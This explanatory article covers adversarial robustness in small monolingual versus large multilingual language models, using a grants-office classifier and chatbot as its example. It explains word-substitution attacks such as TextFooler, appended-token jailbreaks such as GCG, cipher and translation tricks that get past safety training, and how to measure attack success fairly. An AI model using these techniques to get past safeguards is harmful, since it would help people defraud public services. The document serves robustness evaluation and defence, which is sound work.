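# Model size, language coverage and adversarial robustness in language models

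## The choice between a small dedicated model and a large shared one

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps working properly while someone tries to make it fail. For most of the world's languages, it is tied to the size of the models available. In South Africa, for example, the Department of Public Service and Administration launched Batho Pele AI at the end of July 2026, a chatbot that answers questions about public service policy in nine of the country's official languages. It is first meant to save officials time searching for circulars, according to SAnews' *DPSA to launch Batho Pele AI Chatbot* (2026). ITWeb's *DPSA intros multilingual AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the minister hopes to extend it later to services such as health, home affairs and social grants. People who contact a grants office have money at stake.

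Suppose such an office wants a program that sorts incoming messages by topic and flags likely fraud, or an assistant that answers applicants, in a language with few web pages and books online. Some people will word a claim to get past the filter, and others will try to get the assistant to draft a fake official notice. *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) points to documented cases of people exploiting models' poor performance in Amharic to push harmful content at vulnerable groups in Ethiopia. The office can use a small *dedicated model*, usually called monolingual, which is trained only on its language, or a larger *shared model*, usually called multilingual, whose parameters serve many languages.

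### What is inside a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text which pieces of text tend to go together. These pieces, called *tokens*, may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The fixed list of tokens a model can handle is its *vocabulary*. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A word missing from the vocabulary is split into several tokens, which happens more often in languages other than English.

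The model stores everything it has learned in its *parameters*, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Some of them form the *embedding table*, which stores one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary item. The rest, the *body parameters*, combine the vectors of neighbouring tokens so that the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The total number of parameters, or *parameter count*, is the usual measure of a model's size and a rough guide to its *capacity*, meaning how much it can represent.

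Models are normally trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, developers hide parts of ordinary text and adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the hidden parts more accurately. This requires an enormous amount of text, but the text doesn't need to be labeled. In *fine-tuning*, they train the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the specific task, such as messages that grants staff have already sorted by topic.

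Language models have two main designs. An *encoder* processes the whole text at once, using context on both sides of each token, and produces vectors that summarise the text. To make a classifier, developers add a small output layer, the classification head, which converts these vectors into a score for each label, and then train the whole model on labelled examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives spam detection as a typical use. A *decoder* generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it and appending the prediction. Chat assistants are decoders with further training, including *safety training*, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests.

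Encoders suit classification and decoders suit generation. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) examines this division with pairs of models trained on the same data. But a decoder can easily be turned into a classifier. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) do this by replacing the final layer, which scores possible next tokens, with a classification head. The grants office could do the same with a small decoder in its own language if it could find nothing else.

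### Adversarial inputs and how to count them

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has deliberately altered or written to make a model fail. For example, the office's classifier might correctly file the message "My child's grant did not arrive this month" under payments. If someone changes "grant" to "allowance", the classifier might file it under schools, although a human clerk would file both versions under the same heading.

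Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out what a fair attack of this kind requires. People must still give the altered text the same label, it must mean the same thing, and it must read naturally. In symbols, if F is the classifier, X the original and X′ the altered text, the attacker needs

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a score for similarity of meaning and ε the lowest score the attacker will accept. Their attack, TextFooler, finds such a text without any view of the model's insides. It deletes each word in turn to see which deletions most disturb the classifier's confidence scores, then tries synonyms for the most influential words until the label changes.

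The condition on meaning matters because changing a word can make a different label reasonable. In Lent's example, "people" is automatically replaced with "tourists", and a sentence labelled as science could then just as well count as travel. If the classifier labels the new sentence "travel", it is hard to say that it has been fooled.

An attacker targeting a chat model usually starts with a request the model refuses and looks for a version it will answer. The attacker might reword the request, translate it, or append a string of odd-looking tokens found by a search procedure. There are no correct labels to check the reply against, so a person or, often in practice, another language model has to judge whether it actually gives the attacker what they wanted.

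Two numbers describe how a classifier fares. *Clean accuracy* is its accuracy on ordinary inputs that nobody has attacked. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works, and for classifiers it counts only inputs that the model got right beforehand. Take 200 messages that staff have sorted by hand. The program gets 150 right, so its clean accuracy is 75%. An attacker reworks those 150 and flips 60 of them:

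attack success rate = 60 / 150 = 40%

The calculation excludes the 50 messages that the program misclassified before the attack. Howe and colleagues exclude such messages because a wrong answer after the attack could reflect a lack of ability just as well as a lack of robustness. Dividing by all 200 messages would also make weak classifiers look more robust than they are, since a program with few right answers has few that an attack can turn wrong. For chat models, they likewise attack only requests that the model refused in their original form.

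Still, the attack success rate can mislead when it stands alone. A program that files every single message under payments has a rate of zero, because no rewording changes its answer, and it is useless. What the office will experience under attack depends on both numbers:

accuracy after attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%

A second program with the same 40% rate but a clean accuracy of 50% would be down to 30%.

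### Lent's claim

Lent attacked classifiers in up to 70 languages and concluded that dedicated models often have too few parameters to be properly secure, and that training on many languages helps but does not guarantee security. These findings seem to favor the large shared model, which may be the right choice for the grants office. But they combine the effects of model size and language coverage, which the office would want to know separately.

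- Does size help by itself, with everything else held the same?
- Does sharing languages help by itself, at a given size?
- Can something else take the place of either, such as training on attacked examples or putting a filter in front of the model?

Which model to buy depends on whether robustness comes from size or from sharing across languages. If it came from size alone, a large model for one language would work as well as a large one for a hundred, provided someone could build it. If it came from sharing, a modest model covering a few related languages might be enough. An office with good substitutes for both size and sharing could keep its small model and spend the money on defences.

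### Why small languages have small models

Whether anyone could build that large dedicated model depends mostly on how much text is available. Large training runs now take trillions of tokens. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) gathered web text for over 1,000 languages, but about 40% of the documents in the crawl were in English, and all other languages shared the rest. Cleaning reduces the supply further, because language-identification software confuses closely related languages. Even for Swahili, which is widely spoken, *FineWeb2* got the best results by discarding almost 65% of the text that the software had labelled as Swahili.

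Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) show in *Goldfish* how much text is available for smaller languages. They merged several large text collections, dropped languages for which they had only Bible text, and trained small dedicated text generators for the remaining 350. For 215 of these languages, no dedicated generator had been publicly available before. The table gives the number of languages that reached each amount of text, adjusted for scripts that need more bytes to express the same content. The last column gives the model size suggested by a common rule of thumb, one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text.

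| Text | Roughly equivalent English tokens | Languages with that much | Parameters in the Goldfish model | Parameters by the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 1 million | 350 | 39 million | 50,000 |
| 10 MB | 2 million | 288 | 39 million | 100,000 |
| 100 MB | 20 million | 166 | 125 million | 1 million |
| 1 GB | 200 million | 83 | 125 million | 10 million |

There are more than 7,000 languages, and many have less than 5 MB of publicly available text. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 MB produced "a few years of the most of the most of the most", while the one trained on 1 GB produced "a species of fish that are found in the sea".

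The rule of thumb comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues, 2022), which trained over 400 models and found that the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Its smallest training runs used 5 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the best-supplied row of the table has, so the figures in the last column are only rough extrapolations. The rule also applies only to making the best use of a fixed computing budget when fresh text is plentiful. A team working on a small language may have little text but computing power to spare, in which case it can train on the same text repeatedly, as Chang and colleagues did ten times.

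In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model can gain from repeated passes over 100 million tokens, a realistic supply of text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. They estimated that the best model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. With many passes, the best results came from models 20 to 60 times larger, or roughly 140 to 420 million parameters. Returns then faded, because past a certain point a model overfits, meaning it starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

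Later work pushes the limit outward. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount as the bottom row of the table. Under the standard recipe a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then greatly strengthened the weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values and so curbs memorisation, to as much as 30 times its customary level. Now every increase in size helped. Their fitted curve for the prediction error (the *loss*, where lower is better) is

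loss ≈ 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N the parameter count in billions. Going from 150 million parameters to 1.4 billion takes the loss from about 3.8 to about 3.5. After that almost nothing is left to gain, because on this text no single model trained by their recipe, however large, is expected to get below 3.43. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, add that a shortage of text costs large models more than small ones, even with strong weight decay.

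Lent writes that a lack of resources rules out larger dedicated models for most languages. That seems right overall but somewhat too strong for the few dozen languages with a gigabyte or more of text, which could probably support dedicated models several times larger than the 125 million parameters they have in Goldfish. These experiments don't show whether the extra size would make the models harder to fool, because they all measure how well a model predicts text and none involves an attacker.

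Everyone else usually gets to a larger model by adding text from other languages. *M³ Scaling Law* (Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada, 2024) compared training recipes for Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili under fixed computing budgets. With enough text in the target language, training on it alone worked best. Below a threshold that depends on the budget, it was better to mix in English and save more of the target-language text for a final stage of training. The drawback of adding languages is the *curse of multilinguality*, in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as developers add more of them. Developers therefore tend to make shared models big. The Goldfish models have at most 125 million parameters, while the shared models that Chang and colleagues compared them with have up to several billion, so these comparisons vary both size and language coverage.

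## Reasons to expect larger models to be harder to fool

Most of the theory linking model size to robustness comes from research on image classifiers and applies only partly to text. A computer stores an image as a list of pixel values, so an attacker can change every value slightly without changing what a person sees, and researchers can set an exact limit on the size of the change.

### Small networks that learn a task but cannot learn it robustly

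Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. At each size they compared ordinary training on clean images with *adversarial training*, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs with the correct answers so that it learns to resist them. They made the attacked images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the permitted change.

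The small networks could learn to recognise digits accurately from clean images, but under adversarial training they ended up giving the same answer for every image. Networks with enough capacity avoided this problem, and the best one still got 89% of the digits right under the strongest attack in the tests.

Their geometric explanation starts with red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, separated by a straight line. An attacker can move each dot anywhere within a small square around it. Some of the squares cross the line, so the attacker can push those dots to the other side. A boundary that keeps all the red squares on one side and all the blue squares on the other has to bend around them, and a model needs more capacity to represent a bent boundary than a straight one.

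Larger networks trained only on clean images also did better against a simple one-step attack. This finding soon drew objections. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) confirmed that larger networks were more resistant to this family of attacks, but found no gain from size against a stronger attack based on a different optimisation method. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argued that the robust models released by Mądry and colleagues left much of their capacity unused, and that surplus capacity is a liability. Neither objection applies to the narrower result that adversarial training fails altogether below a certain network size.

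### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that puts numbers on the need for capacity. It measures robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the steepest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. For a model f, it is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

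for every pair of inputs x and x′. Suppose a classifier outputs a score near +1 for fraud and near −1 for an honest message. If L is 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.1. If L is 32, the same move could change it by as much as 3.2, which is more than enough to turn one label into the other.

Fitting n training examples normally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke showed that fitting them *smoothly*, with a small Lipschitz constant, takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of each input (for an image, the number of pixel values). A model with p parameters that fits noisy data closely must have

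L ≥ roughly √(nd / p).

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Take a million examples with a thousand dimensions each, so that nd is a billion:

- with p = 1 million, L is at least about √1,000 ≈ 32
- with p = 1 billion, L is at least about √1 = 1

The small model has enough parameters to fit the data, but only with a function that is very steep somewhere. Halving the lower limit on L, the function's maximum steepness, takes four times as many parameters.

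The proof uses isoperimetry, a fact about high-dimensional spaces which implies that, for many kinds of data, a smooth function stays close to its average value on almost all inputs. Suppose coin tosses decide whether each label is +1 or −1, and we choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Because the function hardly varies, there is at least one of the two label values that it takes with probability at most about e^(−d/L²) on a random input. The chance that it matches all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).

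That is a tiny number, but training searches through many functions. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably from one another. The chance that at least one of them is smooth and also matches the labels is at most about

e^p × e^(−nd/L²) = e^(p − nd/L²).

This is practically zero unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the bound above in another form.

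The bound is also close to the best possible, because a very crude model nearly meets it. This model stores all n training inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and places a small smooth bump of the right sign at each input. The resulting function is smooth and fits every example. It satisfies the law but is useless, because in a high-dimensional space almost every new input falls outside all the bumps, where the output is zero.

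Under the law's assumptions, a model needs enough parameters to be robust, but having them is far from sufficient, because training may not find a good robust function even when one exists. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack, but that nothing in ordinary training favours them. One kind of network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

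### How far the law carries over to text

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the model fits them more closely than that randomness should allow, which means it has memorised some mistakes. The first assumption is realistic for the grants office, since staff will disagree about where some messages belong. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer could avoid the second, and therefore the trade-off, by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. But by their theorem, distillation, which means training a small model to copy a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large model.

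Later work has relaxed several of the other assumptions:

- The original theorem limits how large individual parameters may be, and Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks without this limit can break the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that common two-layer networks obey it without any limit.
- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) treats classifiers, where the original mainly concerned numerical predictions. It also arrives at a number of parameters of order nd, for classifiers that fit their training data and keep a safe margin of confidence.
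- *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the bound to data in which extreme values are more common, provided the model meets an extra condition on its capacity.

The argument for larger models still needs some assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped isoperimetry, and according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of its bounds for data that are merely bounded is of order n^(1/d). For a million examples in a thousand dimensions, that is about 1.01. A bound that low, which does not depend on the number of parameters p, gives no reason to use a larger model.

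Text adds another difficulty because it has no small steps. An attacker can replace the word "grant" but cannot change it by 1%. The model does turn each token into a vector, and vectors can vary smoothly, so one could apply the law to the part of the model that processes the vectors. If the vectors for "grant" and "allowance" lie close together, a smooth model has to give similar scores to two messages that differ only in that word. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that synonyms lie close together. Most points in the vector space also correspond to no token, so a model could be steep only at points that no actual message reaches. That steepness would raise the Lipschitz constant and make the model look less robust, although an attacker who has to write real words could never exploit it.

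It is also unclear what number to use for d. Images of digits have 784 pixels, but they vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, which would require 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They called these estimates highly speculative.

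The same calculation for the grants office shows how loose the law is. Suppose staff have labelled 10,000 messages of 50 tokens each, and the model represents each token by 1,000 numbers. Then d is 50,000 and nd is 500 million, four times the number of parameters in the largest Goldfish models. If the effective dimension is a hundred times smaller, which is about what Bubeck and Sellke assumed for ImageNet, 5 million parameters would be enough, and even the smallest Goldfish model has 39 million. The law is a good reason to suspect that size matters, but the office can't use it to determine whether its model is too small.

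### What happened when image classifiers grew

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained very deep networks on attacked ImageNet photographs. They tested the networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 16 levels out of 255. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate calculated from their two accuracy figures.

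| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 31.0% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 31.8% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 30.7% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 30.5% |

Xie and Yuille concluded that adversarial training needs much deeper networks than ordinary training does. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks after attack by 2.4 points, while normally trained networks gained only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. However, the attack success rate hardly changed, so most of the 2.4-point gain came from deeper networks classifying more photographs correctly before any attack. That gain is still useful, but it is weak evidence that the deeper networks were harder to fool.

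Two later studies measured how fast robustness grows, both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks of 36 million to 266 million parameters, using many different training recipes. Among the best results at each level of computing, accuracy after attack grew as computing to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computing raises an accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take roughly five million times as much.

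Their best network reached about 60%, while the published record was already 71%, so the training recipe evidently mattered a great deal. They also fell 3.6 points short of one earlier result when they tried to reproduce it with what should have been the same set-up. They trained each configuration only once, so the exponent is a rough estimate.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) got considerably further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They varied model size from 6 million to 316 million parameters, along with the number and quality of training images, most of which came from image generators. They set a record of 73.7% by using the resulting formulas to divide computing power better between model and data. A network with 79 million parameters also beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point, using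 the same amount of computing but more training images. A team working on a small language can't easily copy this, because it would need a program that writes the language well enough to produce extra training text.

The formulas also predicted a ceiling of about 90%, which further scaling would approach very slowly. Reaching it would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. The ceiling turned out to reflect a flaw in the test, because the attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. This is the same problem as Lent's "tourists". Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong and could not reliably identify many of them either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score about 90% on the whole set.

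Both teams concluded that scale alone is not enough, though neither found it useless. Debenedetti and colleagues found that increasing scale brought only small gains, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that reaching human-level robustness would take a disproportionate amount of compute. All their networks had gone through adversarial training, so the results don't show what an office would gain by buying a larger model without such training.

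Some researchers have since studied how much computing a model uses for each answer, rather than its size. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that using more computing per answer improved the robustness of models that handle both images and text, mainly when the attacked inputs still resembled the training data. When the changes to the image were small enough, even models without adversarial training benefited.

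### Features that share dimensions

More recent work looks for the cause of the weakness inside the model. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a payment". In a common account, each feature has its own direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Networks store many more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*.

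Overlap causes interference. When the model reads off how strongly feature j is present, it gets

reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i × (overlap of i and j),

where a_j is the true strength of feature j and the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. Say the feature "fraud" is present at strength 1, and twenty unrelated features each have an overlap of −0.1 with it. Activating all twenty at strength 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −1 to the reading, and the fraud disappears from view.

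Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks in which they could set the number of dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of a thousand attempted attacks succeeded. When they kept the dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy after attack fell steadily. The changes PGD found almost exactly matched those predicted from the overlaps.

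Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found the same relationship in toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. They also found that it works in reverse, with adversarial training reducing the number of features per dimension. If superposition is the main cause, they argue, a model that gives up overlap to become more robust can represent fewer things. A larger model could give up more overlap and still represent as much as a smaller one.

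There is less evidence from realistic networks. In an image classifier of ordinary design, Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones, as the theory predicts. But they could not directly change the network's superposition to test whether its robustness changed. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed one layer of their image classifiers, and the overlaps then predicted the pattern of the attacks much better. They conclude that interference is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, since attacks exploit whatever weakness takes the smallest change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider theory, reports that if a model reads its features with a single linear map, the width it needs to read every combination correctly grows almost with the square of the number of features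 active at once. Protection against an attacker who activates many features would therefore require a much wider model.

If this account holds for language models, how easily they are fooled depends on the number of features per dimension. A multilingual model has more dimensions than a small model dedicated to one language, but it also has to represent the words and grammar of many languages, so adding languages without adding dimensions could make it easier to fool. Features shared across languages would reduce this effect.

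Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay to get more out of large models trained on little text. In the image classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the attacks then followed the overlaps much more closely. A team that trains a large dedicated model this way should therefore test it under attack before assuming that its size makes it safer.

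### Why a more capable model might be easier to fool

The arguments so far concern inputs that an attacker has altered slightly without changing the correct answer. Chat assistants also face attacks that work only if the model understands them. Suppose someone asks the grants office's assistant for a fake official notice and writes the request backwards, in a simple cipher or in another language. A small dedicated model will probably reply with nonsense. A large shared model may understand the request and, if its safety training covered only plainly worded requests, write the notice.

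An attack on a small model sometimes fails because the model has a *capability deficit*, meaning that it cannot understand or carry out the request, rather than because it resists. The deficit does protect the model, but only until someone improves it, and honest applicants also get poor service.

A model that can decode a disguised request may also be able to recognise it as harmful. More capability makes a model easier to fool only where it can understand requests that its safety training has not taught it to refuse. Howe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that scale had made some problems better and others worse. In some tests on chat models, more capable models fell for attacks that weaker ones could not follow. A gap between understanding and safety training could easily arise in some languages, because a model can learn a language from its pretraining text without ever seeing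 a refusal written in it.

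## Setting up a comparison that isolates model size

A large model will probably differ from a small one in its training text, vocabulary and perhaps basic design, as well as in size. If the grants office attacks both to see which fails more often, any of these differences could explain the result. Even if the models are well matched, the comparison will mislead if the attacker gains more from each attempt on one of them.

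### Running the test

The tester should first state what the attacker can see and change. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send the model texts and see its answers, sometimes with confidence scores. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has a full copy of the model and can calculate which changes to the text would change the answer most. Lent's main attack is a black-box one that replaces words. Howe and colleagues used three attacks that leave the original text unchanged and add a string of 10 or 25 tokens, usually at the end. One of them, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is a white-box attack that improves the string step by step. Applicants who want to fool the office's filter can replace words and add text, but they normally have no copy of the model, so a black-box test is closer to the office's situation.

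The next step is to fix the attack and its *budget*, which is how much effort the attacker may put into each input. Howe and colleagues allowed GCG ten steps per text on spam and film reviews but only two on some other tasks, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, where all models look alike. Because the budgets differ, their figures allow comparisons between models on the same task but not between tasks. Lent's attack considers up to 50 replacements for each word. For a text of 21 words, the average length of the English texts in one of Lent's two datasets, the attack tries at most 21 deletions and 21 × 50 = 1,050 replacements.

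The attack should target only inputs that the model handled correctly, for the reasons given earlier. A side effect is that each model then faces a different set of inputs. Suppose a small model gets 150 of 200 messages right, and a large model gets the same 150 right plus 30 harder ones. An attacker flips 60 of the shared 150 on each model, and 24 of the 30 harder messages on the large one:

- small model: 60 / 150 = 40%
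- large model: (60 + 24) / 180 ≈ 47%

The two models did equally well on the messages that both got right before the attack, and the large model still has more right answers after it (96 against 90). The attack's success rate nevertheless makes the large model look easier to fool. A second success rate, covering only the inputs that every model got right before the attack, would show the equal performance.

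Clean accuracy belongs beside the attack success rate, and it helps to know what guessing would score. Lent compares each classifier with a guesser who picks labels at random in proportion to how common they are. If the labels have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, this guesser's accuracy is

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k².

If three topics make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the messages, guessing each topic at random in proportion to its frequency would be right 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), so a classifier with a clean accuracy of 50% has learned very little. Lent left out one multilingual model, mT5, because some of the classifiers built on it did not beat this kind of guessing. Howe and colleagues include a similarly difficult task, in which the model must pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations. The smallest and largest models they tested from Pythia, a family of text generators in ten sizes,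 both had a clean accuracy of only 61% in their worst runs. Random guessing would give about 50% on this task, so many of the correct answers available to attack were probably lucky guesses.

Only one factor should vary at a time. The labelled examples and fine-tuning settings are the easiest to keep equal, and Lent used the same batch size and initial learning rate for every model. Equal settings can still suit one model size better than another, so it is worth trying a few settings for each model before the attack.

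Chance also affects each fine-tuning run, for example through the order in which the model receives its training examples. Lent repeated every experiment with three *random seeds*, the numbers that set these random choices, and averaged the results. Howe and colleagues used at least three seeds for their classifiers and reported the median, lowest and highest values, which show how much the results varied between runs. Repeating the fine-tuning does not show how the results would change if the developers pretrained the model again.

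Nor does it make up for a small number of test messages. Lent's attacks covered 134 inputs per model and language on average. For a success rate near 50%, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 134) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

in either direction. With 500 inputs it falls to about 4.4 points. Averages over dozens of languages, like Lent's, are steadier than this, but an office testing two models in its own language should not read much into a gap of five points.

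People must then check that the attacked texts still deserve their original labels. Howe and colleagues designed two tasks in which the labels are certain to hold. In one, the model is told to pick the longer of two words and ignore everything after the second, so nothing the attacker adds can change the right answer. For the other classification tasks, they checked a random sample by hand. Lent had to drop some of TextFooler's safeguards, including the comparison of whole sentences for meaning, because the necessary software does not exist for most of the languages. Speakers of eight languages then judged ten pairs of texts each. The original label still fitted in 75 of the 80 pairs, though only 29 of the altered texts were both fluent and grammatical. It would be better to do this check separately for each model, because a model that is harder to fool may force the attacker to change more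 words, which makes it more likely that the text's meaning has changed.

### Equal steps and equal compute

Ten steps against a larger model take more computing than ten steps against a smaller one. Howe and colleagues estimate the amount with a standard approximation, in which passing D tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, and working backwards through the model to find which changes would help takes about 4ND more. A step against a model with ten times the parameters therefore takes about ten times as much computing.

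Whether the attacker gets equal steps or equal compute can decide which model looks safer. Suppose a large model has ten times the parameters of a small one, and an attack succeeds at these rates:

| Model | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 65% |
| Large | 50% | 75% |

At 100 steps each, the small model is more robust. But the compute needed for 100 steps against the large model is enough for 1,000 against the small one, and at equal compute the large model is more robust by 50% to 65%. Comparing at equal compute always favours the larger model in this way. Howe and colleagues found a real example in Qwen2.5, a more recent family of models. The different sizes took a similar number of steps to fool, so size brought little benefit by that measure, but the larger models always took more compute to attack.

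Howe and colleagues often use a third measure, which divides the compute used for the attack by the compute used to pretrain the model. All Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × N × 300 billion operations. The parameter count N appears in both quantities and cancels out, which makes this measure equivalent to counting steps. This equivalence doesn't hold across the Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on different amounts of text. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones, so an equal share of pretraining compute gives the attacker about 1.7 times as many steps against the smallest model.

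The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. Someone who tries to get past the office's filter through a web form uses the office's computers and is limited mainly by how many messages they can send before a clerk notices, so the comparison should use an equal number of queries. Equal compute makes more sense for someone who runs the attack at home on their own copy of the model.

A step also means different things in different attacks. Howe and colleagues ran GCG with 128 candidate strings per step, so ten steps test 1,280 candidates. They gave the same number of tries to a much cruder attack that adds random tokens.

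### Counting the parameters

A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much processing it does, because a large vocabulary can account for most of the parameters. The models Lent compared are all *transformers*, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes the vectors for a text through a stack of similar layers, and its *width* is the number of values in each vector.

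A layer has two main parts. The attention part, which combines information from different tokens, uses four square grids of parameters, each width × width. The second part expands each vector to four times the width and then shrinks it again, which takes two grids of 4 × width² parameters each. Together that makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared. The embedding table needs one vector for every vocabulary item, so for the whole model

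parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² + vocabulary × width.

The first term counts the body parameters and the second the embedding table. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, give an equivalent formula. According to Chang and colleagues, the larger Goldfish models have 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000:

- body: 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 84.9 million
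- embedding table: 50,000 × 768 = 38.4 million
- total: 123.3 million, against a reported 125 million

The formula leaves out a few small components, which explains the gap of a million or two.

The table repeats this calculation for the shared models in Lent's main comparison. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained on Wikipedia in over 100 languages. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R on web text in 100 languages and released it in two sizes. Glot500 covers 511 languages. To build it, Imani, Lin and colleagues (2023, *Glot500*) added 151,000 items to the vocabulary of XLM-R base and continued its training. Parameter counts are in millions.

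| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | Body | Embedding table | Calculated total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, smaller | 4 | 512 | 50,000 | 12.6 | 25.6 | 38.2 | 39 |
| Goldfish, larger | 12 | 768 | 50,000 | 84.9 | 38.4 | 123.3 | 125 |
| mBERT | 12 | 768 | 119,000 | 84.9 | 91.4 | 176.3 | 178 |
| XLM-R base | 12 | 768 | 250,000 | 84.9 | 192.0 | 276.9 | 279 |
| Glot500 | 12 | 768 | 401,000 | 84.9 | 308.0 | 392.9 | 395 |
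| XLM-R large | 24 | 1,024 | 250,000 | 302.0 | 256.0 | 558.0 | 560 |

Lent reports 197 million parameters and a vocabulary of 110,000 for mBERT. These figures need correcting, and the parameter count is almost certainly a mistake. The formula gives only 169 million parameters for a vocabulary of that size, and 197 million would require about 146,000 items. Abdaoui, Pradel and Sigel (2020), in *Load What You Need*, report a vocabulary of 119,000 and a total of 178 million parameters, which fits the formula. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) gives the same total, with 86 million in the body and 92 million in the embedding table. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020) gives 177 million, and Conneau and colleagues give 172 million.

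More importantly, the larger Goldfish models, mBERT, XLM-R base and Glot500 all have bodies of the same size. XLM-R base has about 154 million more parameters than a larger Goldfish model, all of them in the embedding table. Most of these go unused when the office classifies a message in its own language, because the model looks up vectors only for the tokens in that message.

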